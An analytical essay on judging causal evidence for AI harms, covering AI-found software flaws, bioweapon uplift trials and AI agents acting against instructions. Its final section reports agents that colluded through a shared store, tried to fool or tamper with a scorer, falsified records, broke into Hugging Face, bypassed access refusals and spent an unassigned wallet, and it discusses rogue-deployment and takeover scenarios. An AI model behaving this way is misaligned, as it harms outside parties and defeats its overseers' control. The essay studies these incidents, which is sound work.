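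### When a warning prevents the attack

AI could also lead to mass attacks by finding flaws in widely used software. Suppose security researchers use AI to find a serious flaw in software that runs a million websites. The software's developers release a fix and publicly warn every site to install it.

Five days later, attackers have broken into decoy servers that a researcher deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody has reported mass attacks. This might seem to count against the arrow

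AI finds a flaw → mass attacks.

But the same discovery also sets off a second pathway:

AI finds a flaw → public warning → sites apply the fix or limit access → fewer attacks

Suppose a flaw affects one million sites, and attackers would break into 5% of those left unprotected. With no warning, they break into 50,000. If a warning leads owners to fix 98% of the sites in time, attackers break into 1,000 of the remaining 20,000. An unprotected site has a 5% chance of being broken into in both cases, but someone who looked only at the total number of break-ins would see a 98% fall and might conclude that the flaw had never been very dangerous.

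A fair test of the first arrow must therefore use sites that nobody protected. Decoy servers suit this test because their owners deliberately leave them unprotected. In this example, the successful attacks on them show that the flaw can be exploited and that somebody is trying to exploit it. They don't show how many ordinary sites would have been breached, since attackers may find a decoy sooner than an obscure shop's website, or recognise it and stay away.

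Five days without reported attacks is also too short a period to be strong evidence. Murray and colleagues cite a report by two British agencies which found that criminals can usually get a working attack within a week of a fix coming out, and that 10% of devices may still lack the fix four months later. A long period without reported attacks, while many sites were still unprotected, would be much better evidence against the arrow. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) presents a way to estimate an organisation's daily risk from known flaws, and one version assumes that the risk falls as a flaw gets older. If that is right, the early months matter most. Even so, a lack of attacks on one flaw would be weak evidence about the next hundred that AI finds.

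A mass attack would not settle the matter either, because to blame AI for it, an investigator would need to know whether people would have found the same flaw soon afterwards without AI. AI may even have reduced the danger by letting the researchers find the flaw before criminals did.

SaferAI's models mostly omit this second pathway. Murray and colleagues say they left out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They may be right on average, but the omission makes a failed forecast hard to interpret. If the models predict a large rise in damage and none comes, the experts may have overestimated the attackers, or companies may have read the warnings and acted on them. Forecasters can make these explanations easier to tell apart by stating in advance how quickly they expect defenders to respond, for example what share of sites will have a fix within a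 week.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

It helps to ask experts for numbers because verbal descriptions are harder to test. Jackson and colleagues list the levels of cyber capability at which AI companies have said they would take extra precautions. Anthropic's was an ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, and people can argue indefinitely about what counts as significant. Magic, a smaller company, included a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure, which people can at least try to measure.

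Murray and colleagues make this argument for whole models in their methodology paper. If a model predicts ten times the baseline damage and yearly figures barely change, the modelers know they have to review it. Numbers for each step also let critics say exactly where they disagree. Someone who thinks ransomware groups get into only 30% of the networks they try, not 60%, can halve the $102 million and argue about that step alone.

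The main objection is false precision. For the ransomware scenario with late-2025 AI, the language model's estimates gave yearly damage of $9 million to $1.7 billion, a nearly 200-fold range. AI could double the damage without taking it outside that range. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, where there is little historical data. Broad bands better reflect what the experts know, but they also make the forecast harder to refute, since most outcomes would fall within a band from $10 million to $1 billion.

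The experts also have no track record at this task. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link a benchmark score to the number of attackers or their chance of success. They point out that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop their methods. But those industries could learn from recorded failures of the same equipment, while cybercriminals change their methods once defenders catch up.

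Scoring old estimates against later events would begin to build such a record. This is possible because the nine experts gave ranges and said how confident they were. If an expert was 90% confident in each of many ranges, about nine in ten should contain the true value. But the experts' 50 estimates cover five levels of AI capability for each of ten factors, and only one level can match the best AI available in a given year. That leaves at most ten estimates to score, and several of them are about quantities that nobody counts.

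A company that sees many attacks can go further and let its own data gradually replace the expert. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* takes this approach, starting from experts' values and moving towards the organisation's own experience. Suppose a company gives an expert's estimate of 60% for break-ins the same weight as ten observed attempts, six of them successful. It then records 100 real attempts, of which 30 succeed. The updated estimate is

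(6 + 30) / (10 + 100) = 33%.

After 100 attempts, the expert's opinion has little effect on the estimate. But for sabotage of a large electricity network, there may be no attempts to count for years, so the estimate would stay almost exactly where the expert put it.

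## Biological weapons, where no AI-enabled attack is on record

As of early December 2026, no biological attack involving AI is publicly known, so investigators have even less to count than they do for cyberattacks. In September, *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) called for layers of defence before AI-enabled bioweapons become "demonstrably effective", which implies that they were not yet. An attack could have gone unrecognised, since an outbreak can look natural and an attacker has no reason to mention using a chatbot.

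In outline, the pathway is:

intent → access to a capable model → assistance → production of a germ or toxin → release → casualties

Chin wrote in 2025 that there were no credible claims that AI had suggested a previously unknown route to a biological weapon. On that view, AI matters mainly through uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they had before. Most of the dispute is therefore about one arrow in the causal map, from assistance to production.

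### What five quiet years show

On a generous count that starts in 2022, when ChatGPT came out, five years have passed without a known attack. If the probability of an attack is p in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of five years without one is (1 − p)⁵.

| Yearly probability of an attack | Chance of five quiet years |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1% |
| 45% | 5% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 2% | 90.4% |
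| 0.1% | 99.5% |

At the usual 95% confidence level, the absence of recorded attacks rules out only a yearly probability of attack above 45%. Few people would put the risk anywhere near that high, but they need reasons other than this record to support a lower estimate.

The record is just as unhelpful in a more realistic dispute. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk at 2% and another at 0.1%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how far the evidence favours the first expert over the second, is

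0.904 / 0.995 = 0.91.

Someone who began with equal confidence in the two experts should now favour the second, who gave the lower figure, by 52 to 48. Reaching 20 to one would take about 156 years without an attack.

Even this estimate treats all five years alike, although the models of 2022 could do far less than those of 2026. If only the latest models can give real help, there has been only one relevant year without an attack, which is compatible with a yearly probability of up to 95%. For the same reason, the absence of attacks is weak evidence that safeguards have prevented them.

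### When silence would count

The absence of recorded attacks is strong evidence against a map that predicts frequent ones. An expert who had put the yearly risk of an attack at 60% would have given five years without one a 1% chance, and should now lower that estimate.

An empty record can also count against a map of rare attacks if the map predicts visible precursors, such as arrests or failed attempts. Suppose the two experts above agree that one in 50 serious attempts ends in an attack, and that half of all attempts become public. A 2% yearly risk of an attack then implies about one attempt a year, and 2.5 public attempts in five years. A 0.1% risk implies 0.125 public attempts over the same period. The chance of seeing no public attempts in five years is about 8% on the first map (e^−2.5) and 88% on the second (e^−0.125), so seeing none would favour the lower figure by about 11 to one.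 But an expert who thinks that attackers rarely fail, or rarely get caught, predicts few visible precursors, so their absence is only weak evidence against that expert's map.

There have been possible precursors to an AI-enabled attack. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). The users hid their countries while asking for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins, according to Kaelber (*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, 2026). ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) reports that the company stopped them.

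These five cases are good evidence that people with relevant training seek this kind of assistance, but weaker evidence that they intend harm. Research on dangerous pathogens can serve defence as well as attack, and a scientist might hide their location because the developer doesn't offer its service in that country. The cases also don't show how often people seek such assistance because, like the threat reports on cyberattacks, they cover only what one company caught and chose to publish.

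### Trials in the laboratory

Researchers can test the causal link from AI assistance to weapon production without waiting for an attack. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign some people to use AI and others to use only older tools, then ask both groups to do a harmless version of the work. Randomization removes confounding by prior skill.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, held in the summer of 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks, 76 of them worked with only the internet. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the classifiers that block dangerous requests switched off. Nobody taught either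 group how to do the tasks, which stood in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate from 6.6% to about a quarter of that, or raising it to about 17%.

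The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had.

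Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would finish without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the trial's interval. The result is therefore clearer evidence against the completion rates they predicted than against the ratio.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers chose after seeing the data, estimated a 1.42-fold effect on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Active Site, which ran the trial, calls this a positive trend in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person who gets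 far in a task also counts as a success at every earlier step, so the comparisons are far from independent.

An earlier pilot supports the same conclusion, but it is weak evidence because it was small. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* describes previous hands-on studies, including this one, as having ten participants or fewer. The pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), asked Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein fragment. Its premise was that a lack of skill often stops untrained people more than a lack of knowledge does.

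### Trials at the computer

AI helps novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others also had models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

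The design is weaker than that of the laboratory trial. Ten participants did most of the question-and-answer tasks, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain by the order of the tasks. The exception was one long virology problem, where AI made no clear difference. For that problem, every participant had the key scientific paper from the start. The researchers suggest this left less for AI to add, but they had also accidentally omitted part of the instructions.

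The two studies used models of the same generation, so newer models can't explain why AI helped so much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds the same gap across several generations, with large uplift in information but low and uncertain uplift over the whole chain of steps. A causal map should therefore split "assistance" into at least two nodes, one for better plans and one for better hands-on laboratory work.

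The comparison group can change which claim a trial tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either a new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work, covered a single pathogen and had no statistically significant result. Even a large trial of this design with a null result would show only that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already provides, and both models could still be far more useful than the internet.

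### Why the novices failed

A null result doesn't show where the pathway failed. A year after the laboratory trial, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND re-examined its notebooks and chat transcripts. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports their analysis of the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection and then assemble them. The original analysis counted anyone who had requested the right pieces, even if they had also requested wrong ones. The new analysis was based on the pieces participants used in their last attempt.

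| People in the AI group | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose the right method | Not separated | 29 |
| Succeeded at the bench | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

So 31 of the 60 failed at a step that needs only a computer, before their manual skill could matter, and the models had often given them wrong advice. Another 17 made a workable choice and still failed. The 41% success rate among people who made a workable choice probably overstates how well the others would have done with the right pieces, because people who spotted those pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, some failures that were originally attributed to hands-on skill clearly began with bad advice.

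Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This makes the 2025 result weaker evidence about today's models. One of the trial's authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial.

Trials may also underestimate the uplift from newer models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a model that recognises an uplift trial may perform worse in it than elsewhere. An apparent fall in uplift between two models might then be caused by the test. Random assignment doesn't remove this error, because everyone in the AI group is using a model that may be underperforming.

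The trial also leaves out experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Such experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. In Anthropic's trials of its own models, biologists with doctorates did better at planning with AI than with the internet alone, though they did not produce a fully workable plan. Guerra also describes scientists using AI to produce new viruses. This shows that AI can help trained scientists produce viruses, but without a comparison group it doesn't show how much they would have managed without AI.

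The novices also did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial therefore did not measure any help AI gives with those steps, and if those steps are the hardest, it made the pathway look easier than it is.

### Is practical skill still the barrier?

Some researchers read this evidence as showing that the need for practical skill protects us. The novices in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if the difficult part is seeing how to do something. Those with AI also found it less helpful as the weeks went on. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found something similar among trained scientists, who use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

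Others think the evidence lags behind the models. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models could already guide motivated users. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) dispute that there is a single skill barrier. They separate routine techniques, which a person can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgment, which takes years, and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only routine techniques.

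The laboratory trial offers some support for both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend on knowledge passed on by a mentor. That supports Jia and colleagues. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks, even though they were given a laboratory and materials. More of them should have finished if routine skills were the only obstacle.

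A repeat of the trial with 2026 models could change minds on both sides. METR's post gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. That uplift would raise the completion rate from about 7% to 22%, and a trial of the same size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting it. If the trial did find it, anyone who regards practical skill as the main barrier should accept that AI had helped many novices overcome that barrier.

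Those who expect AI models to raise completion should reconsider if a trial's transcripts show that the models' advice was right, yet completion barely rises. The trial would need many more participants, because a small one could again miss a real effect. Advocates of this view would also need to say beforehand which models they expect to produce the effect. Otherwise they can answer every null result by pointing to the next release. Their opponents can similarly dismiss a positive result by saying that the real barrier is a step the trial left out.

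A computer test would settle less. Better scores would make it more likely that a model gives good advice, but they would not show what a novice does with that advice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced one such test, with 100 tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. It reports that newer generations of models do better but still have weaknesses.

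The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters considered a human-caused outbreak only twice as likely if a future study were to find fivefold uplift. This is reasonable, because an attacker still needs intent, materials and a way to release the agent, and some human-caused outbreaks would be accidents. The forecasters' estimates moved closer together after they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts, but, as with the cyberattack estimates, this agreement is not evidence that the estimates are accurate.

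### What attacks without AI can add

Uplift trials stop well before release, so the only evidence for the last arrows in the causal map comes from attacks that did not involve AI. Applying this evidence to AI-enabled attacks assumes that AI affects casualties only through the agent an attacker produces and how they release it. If so, casualties are conditionally independent of AI use given the agent and the release method, meaning the same agent released in the same way should do the same harm whether or not AI helped.

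Casualty figures from past attacks apply only to similar attacks. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and infected 17 others, but anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so that toll is little help in estimating casualties from a contagious virus. If AI led attackers to choose a different agent, the old figures would no longer apply.

Chin recounts that investigators concluded the sender knew how to produce the spores and had access to highly sophisticated equipment. The case shows what an expert with a laboratory could do without AI, whereas the fear about AI concerns people who have neither the expertise nor the laboratory.

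Failed attacks are at least as useful as successful ones. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its earlier attempts to use biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. One success and one failure are too few to estimate a success rate, since the 95% interval for one success in two attempts runs from about 1% to 99%. Other failed attempts may also have gone undiscovered.

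Such a case can show why the attackers failed. If they lacked a fact or misread a result, a current model might have corrected them, so their failure offers little reassurance now. If they knew what to do but couldn't do it, the case supports the view that practical skill is the barrier.

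## AI agents acting against instructions

The cyberattacks and biological attacks covered so far begin with a person who intends harm. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, have also broken into other people's systems without anyone asking them to. Developers can store an agent's actions and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out as it works. Investigators can therefore often establish in detail what an agent did, but it is much harder for them to establish why.

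One causal map blames the way developers reward agents in training:

training rewards any success → habit of getting round obstacles → cheating → harm to outsiders

An agent with this habit cheats when its task is blocked, for example because a file it needs is missing. I will call this the blocked-task map. On the rival, power-seeking map, training does something more lasting:

training → lasting aims of the agent's own → power seeking → humans lose control

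Power here means things like login credentials, computing time and freedom from oversight, which help with almost any aim. If the blocked-task map is right, developers could remove much of the danger by repairing broken tasks and the programs that grade them. If the power-seeking map is right, those repairs would remove only one occasion for misbehaviour. Both could be partly right, since a habit that training rewards often enough may come to function like an aim.

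### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts the evidence differently, by means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust.

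A fault tree would join the three conditions with an AND gate, so showing that one is missing would be enough to rule out the harm. But means and opportunity aren't independent, because a more capable agent is also better at finding gaps in the monitoring. The scheme doesn't specify where a motive comes from, so it is compatible with both maps.

METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, and that METR held back some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment.

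METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, in which it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the cases that seemed most interesting. A language model found another 24 in public documents, and companies supplied two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models, so the collection partly reflects how much Anthropic discloses.

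METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stay within their task, and the highest covers agents that resist an active investigation or shutdown. A language model then ranks the cases within each tier. Twenty-five cases involve both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

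No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from the logs, but a case in which an agent had erased the evidence would probably not be in the collection. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept quiet. The scores measure how serious a case was, not what caused it, so an agent could get a high overreach score for cheating on a broken test or for pursuing an aim of its own.

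### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case is an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't let anyone reach the flag.

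Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstruct the main events:

1. On 8 July an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a note asking for ideas in a software store that the agents shared. Others found the note and replied. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
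2. Within hours, agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. Hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it.
3. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents broke into the company's systems, and about 700 joined the attack.
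4. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

The scorer that the agents feared did not exist. OpenAI had never switched on a check of the transcripts, so according to Wijk and colleagues the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated. A map of this attack therefore needs a node for a false belief:

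impossible task → flag obtained by cheating → false belief about the scorer → attack

It is hard to imagine an expert drawing that node in advance. Only someone who could read the agents' reasoning would have found it.

The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues used a language model to label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought when they joined the attack at its peak. The model labelled about 60 as mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail, and the two motives are easy to confuse. The difference matters for prevention because restricting access to the answers would not stop an agent that is looking for the scorer.

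### Two tests for a single case

A single attack can favour one explanation over another, even though it is too little data to calculate a rate. Political scientists, who often have a single war or revolution to explain, use two tests for this. In a hoop test, they look for evidence that must exist if a hypothesis is true. Finding it supports the hypothesis only slightly, but its absence counts heavily against the hypothesis. In a smoking-gun test, they look for evidence that would be very unlikely unless the hypothesis were true. Finding it almost confirms the hypothesis, while its absence is only weak evidence against it.

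With invented numbers, and starting from even odds between a hypothesis and its rival:

| | Chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Chance if the rival is true | Belief in the hypothesis if the evidence is found | Belief if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking-gun test | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

For example, 66% is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50). Evidence that is equally likely under both hypotheses does not change the odds, however alarming it is. Evidence counts as "absent" only if somebody looked where it would have shown up.

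### What the agents' tasks reveal

If the blocked-task map is right, most of the agents on the message board should have had blocked tasks. The independent investigators could not run this hoop test properly on their own data, because OpenAI had selected most of their transcripts by searching for agents that used the board. That left no other agents for comparison.

OpenAI reported that no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. These figures clearly fit the blocked-task map. However, some unsolved tasks may be solvable but very hard, and hard tasks may keep agents running longer, giving them more time to find the board. OpenAI did find that agents with more room to reason joined more often.

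The same figure fits the power-seeking map poorly. Credentials and computing time are useful whether or not a task can be solved, so an agent that sought power for its own sake should have joined regardless of its task. If so, unsolved tasks would have made up roughly 22% of the tasks discussed. The map could still be right if agents look around, and so discover chances to gain power, only when they are stuck, but then this prediction could no longer distinguish it from the other map.

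A blocked task was also far from enough to make an agent join. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the minimum for "tens of thousands", and spread the tasks evenly among them, about 4,400 agents had an unsolved task. Only about 1,200 agents used the board, and neither map explains why the others didn't.

### What the agents' reasoning reveals

Wijk and colleagues allowed each of the 100 agents to have several reasons for joining the attack. The last column below compares those reasons with the two maps.

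| Reason for joining | Agents | Which map predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or reaching it | 97 | Blocked-task |
| Finding solutions or other agents' attempts | 89 | Blocked-task |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 | Both |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 | Both |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 | Neither |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 | Blocked-task |
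| Helping other agents | 21 | Neither |

The two maps overlap most on credentials. An agent seeking power will collect them, but so will an agent that is only trying to pass a test and thinks they might help. Discussing other cases in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi describes models that get round restrictions to complete an assigned task as showing early forms of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same useful steps, such as gaining access. If that is right, the stolen credentials are evidence of how dangerous the agents were but give almost no help in deciding which map is correct.

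Concealment is a better test, because an agent with lasting aims has a strong reason to hide from the people who could shut it down. Some agents interfered with the records of their own actions, but when they gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found frequent reasoning about evading automated security checks, but only rare and weak reasoning about evading people. The power-seeking map therefore does badly on this hoop test, though not as badly as it would if the search had been perfect, because a search would miss well-hidden intentions.

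The blocked-task map assumes that each agent is trying to pass its own test. It therefore does not predict that several agents would risk or give up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help others. This sacrifice is less puzzling given that some of them had already concluded that their own task was lost, and one reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero".

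OpenAI offers another explanation. It trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. This explanation adds a node to the causal map after the event, which is legitimate only if someone then tests it on other cases.

One agent had organised much of the earlier work on fooling the scorer but was not a main coordinator of the attack. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software under test, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection. This would be strong evidence that it was not seeking power, since a power-seeking agent would have had reason to continue. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

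On this evidence, the blocked-task map explains the attack better, at least once it includes a habit of cooperating. This judgment rests on one attack and would be weaker if the agents' written reasons did not drive their actions.

### Whether the benchmark contributed

OpenAI asked the investigators to consider whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed, and Wijk and colleagues answer, in effect, that it had. Impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat. Because the tasks involved existing software, the agents turned to the software store, where they found the message board. Thousands of agents were running at once, some for days, and they got the idea from the benchmark's paper that a scorer would read their transcripts.

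This reconstruction is plausible, but the investigators had no run without the impossible tasks to compare against. OpenAI also has an interest in this explanation, since blaming the benchmark shifts some of the blame away from its model and its security.

OpenAI's own account shows that this behaviour also occurred without ExploitGym. In May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open, and it tried to break through the same software store to reach them. A few days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note in the store asking other agents for the file. In both cases, as in the July attack, the agent's task was blocked, so repairing ExploitGym alone would not have been enough to prevent this behaviour.

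These earlier cases also make it hard to accept OpenAI's description of the attack as an "outlier scenario", because only its scale was new. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had traced a security alert to agents using the store as a message board. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped, which left the agents with what METR calls opportunity.

### The arrow from training

Both maps begin with training, but the outside investigators could not test the link from training to the agents' behaviour. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and could not query the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

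Wijk and colleagues had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind the other 5% of the attackers. They report that it often sided uncritically with the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though every case the researchers found was a small and obvious test. The agents showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, which are the main evidence of motive. But even an unaltered chain of thought can leave out the real cause of an action.

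OpenAI examined the training. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. This kind of cheating increased during the training runs that led to the attack, and in one run the agents also made more attempts to probe systems they were not supposed to touch. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common overall, but its more serious forms increased sharply.

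Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio similarly argues that when the program that scores an agent fails to detect cheating, it rewards the agent anyway, which makes the agent more likely to cheat again (reported in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

The blocked-task map predicts all this. But a model also becomes more capable as it trains, so it may cheat more because it is better at finding ways to. Lasting aims could also grow over the same period. To separate these explanations, a developer could train two versions of a model, one with the rewarded cheating removed from its training, and give both the same impossible tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and search their training data, and that METR would find removal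 experiments like this helpful.

A simpler experiment would rerun the July test with solvable tasks. If the agents still built a message board and attacked outside companies, that would be strong evidence against the blocked-task map.

### A warning or an accident

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is much more pessimistic than OpenAI. Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", citing its scale, the cooperation between agents, the ambition of their projects and their efforts to alter records. Cotra expects that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. They could then draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take control of its work, while governments and armies came to depend on the same systems.

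The percentage is best read as an expression of alarm, because there is no scale for measuring how much of a pathway has been completed, and the remaining steps may be much harder than those already taken. Cotra's stronger point is that these agents worked on fooling a scorer and could have used similar techniques on people.

A more sceptical reading is that the agents were trying too hard to pass a test, which makes "rogue" the wrong word for them. Communicating and hiding evidence helped them towards that goal, and poor isolation made both possible. OpenAI's later tests give this reading some support, because the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The setting therefore matters a great deal, though a model might also behave better because the setting suggests that someone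 is watching.

The sceptics should expect incidents to become rare once developers repair their tasks, graders and networks. Recorded incidents could also fall on Cotra's reading, because agents might become better at hiding. A developer could test these explanations by planting simulated incidents and counting how many its monitors catch. A fall in real incidents would be good news if the monitors kept catching nearly all the planted ones.

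OpenAI has since published more cases, 19 in all by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI often found out months later. Forlini describes one agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data after a government website had refused it access, and another that spent cryptocurrency from a wallet nobody had given it. Both agents questioned whether they should, then went ahead to complete their tasks. Both cases fit the blocked-task map well. In the latest case, which fits less obviously, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings, and the published description mentions no blocked task.

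*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one of the earlier cases involved removing an "obligation to be subservient". That wording seems to support the power-seeking map, but it doesn't settle the motive alone, since an agent might remove such a rule simply because it stood in the way of a task.

The number of published cases is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says there is no clear standard yet for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what an AI's developers want. OpenAI therefore has wide discretion over what to publish. Since the attack, it has also extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, so it may find more cases even if its agents misbehave no more often.

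### Why the last arrows stay untested

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the most detailed argument that such behaviour is unlikely to end in catastrophe. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive misalignment.

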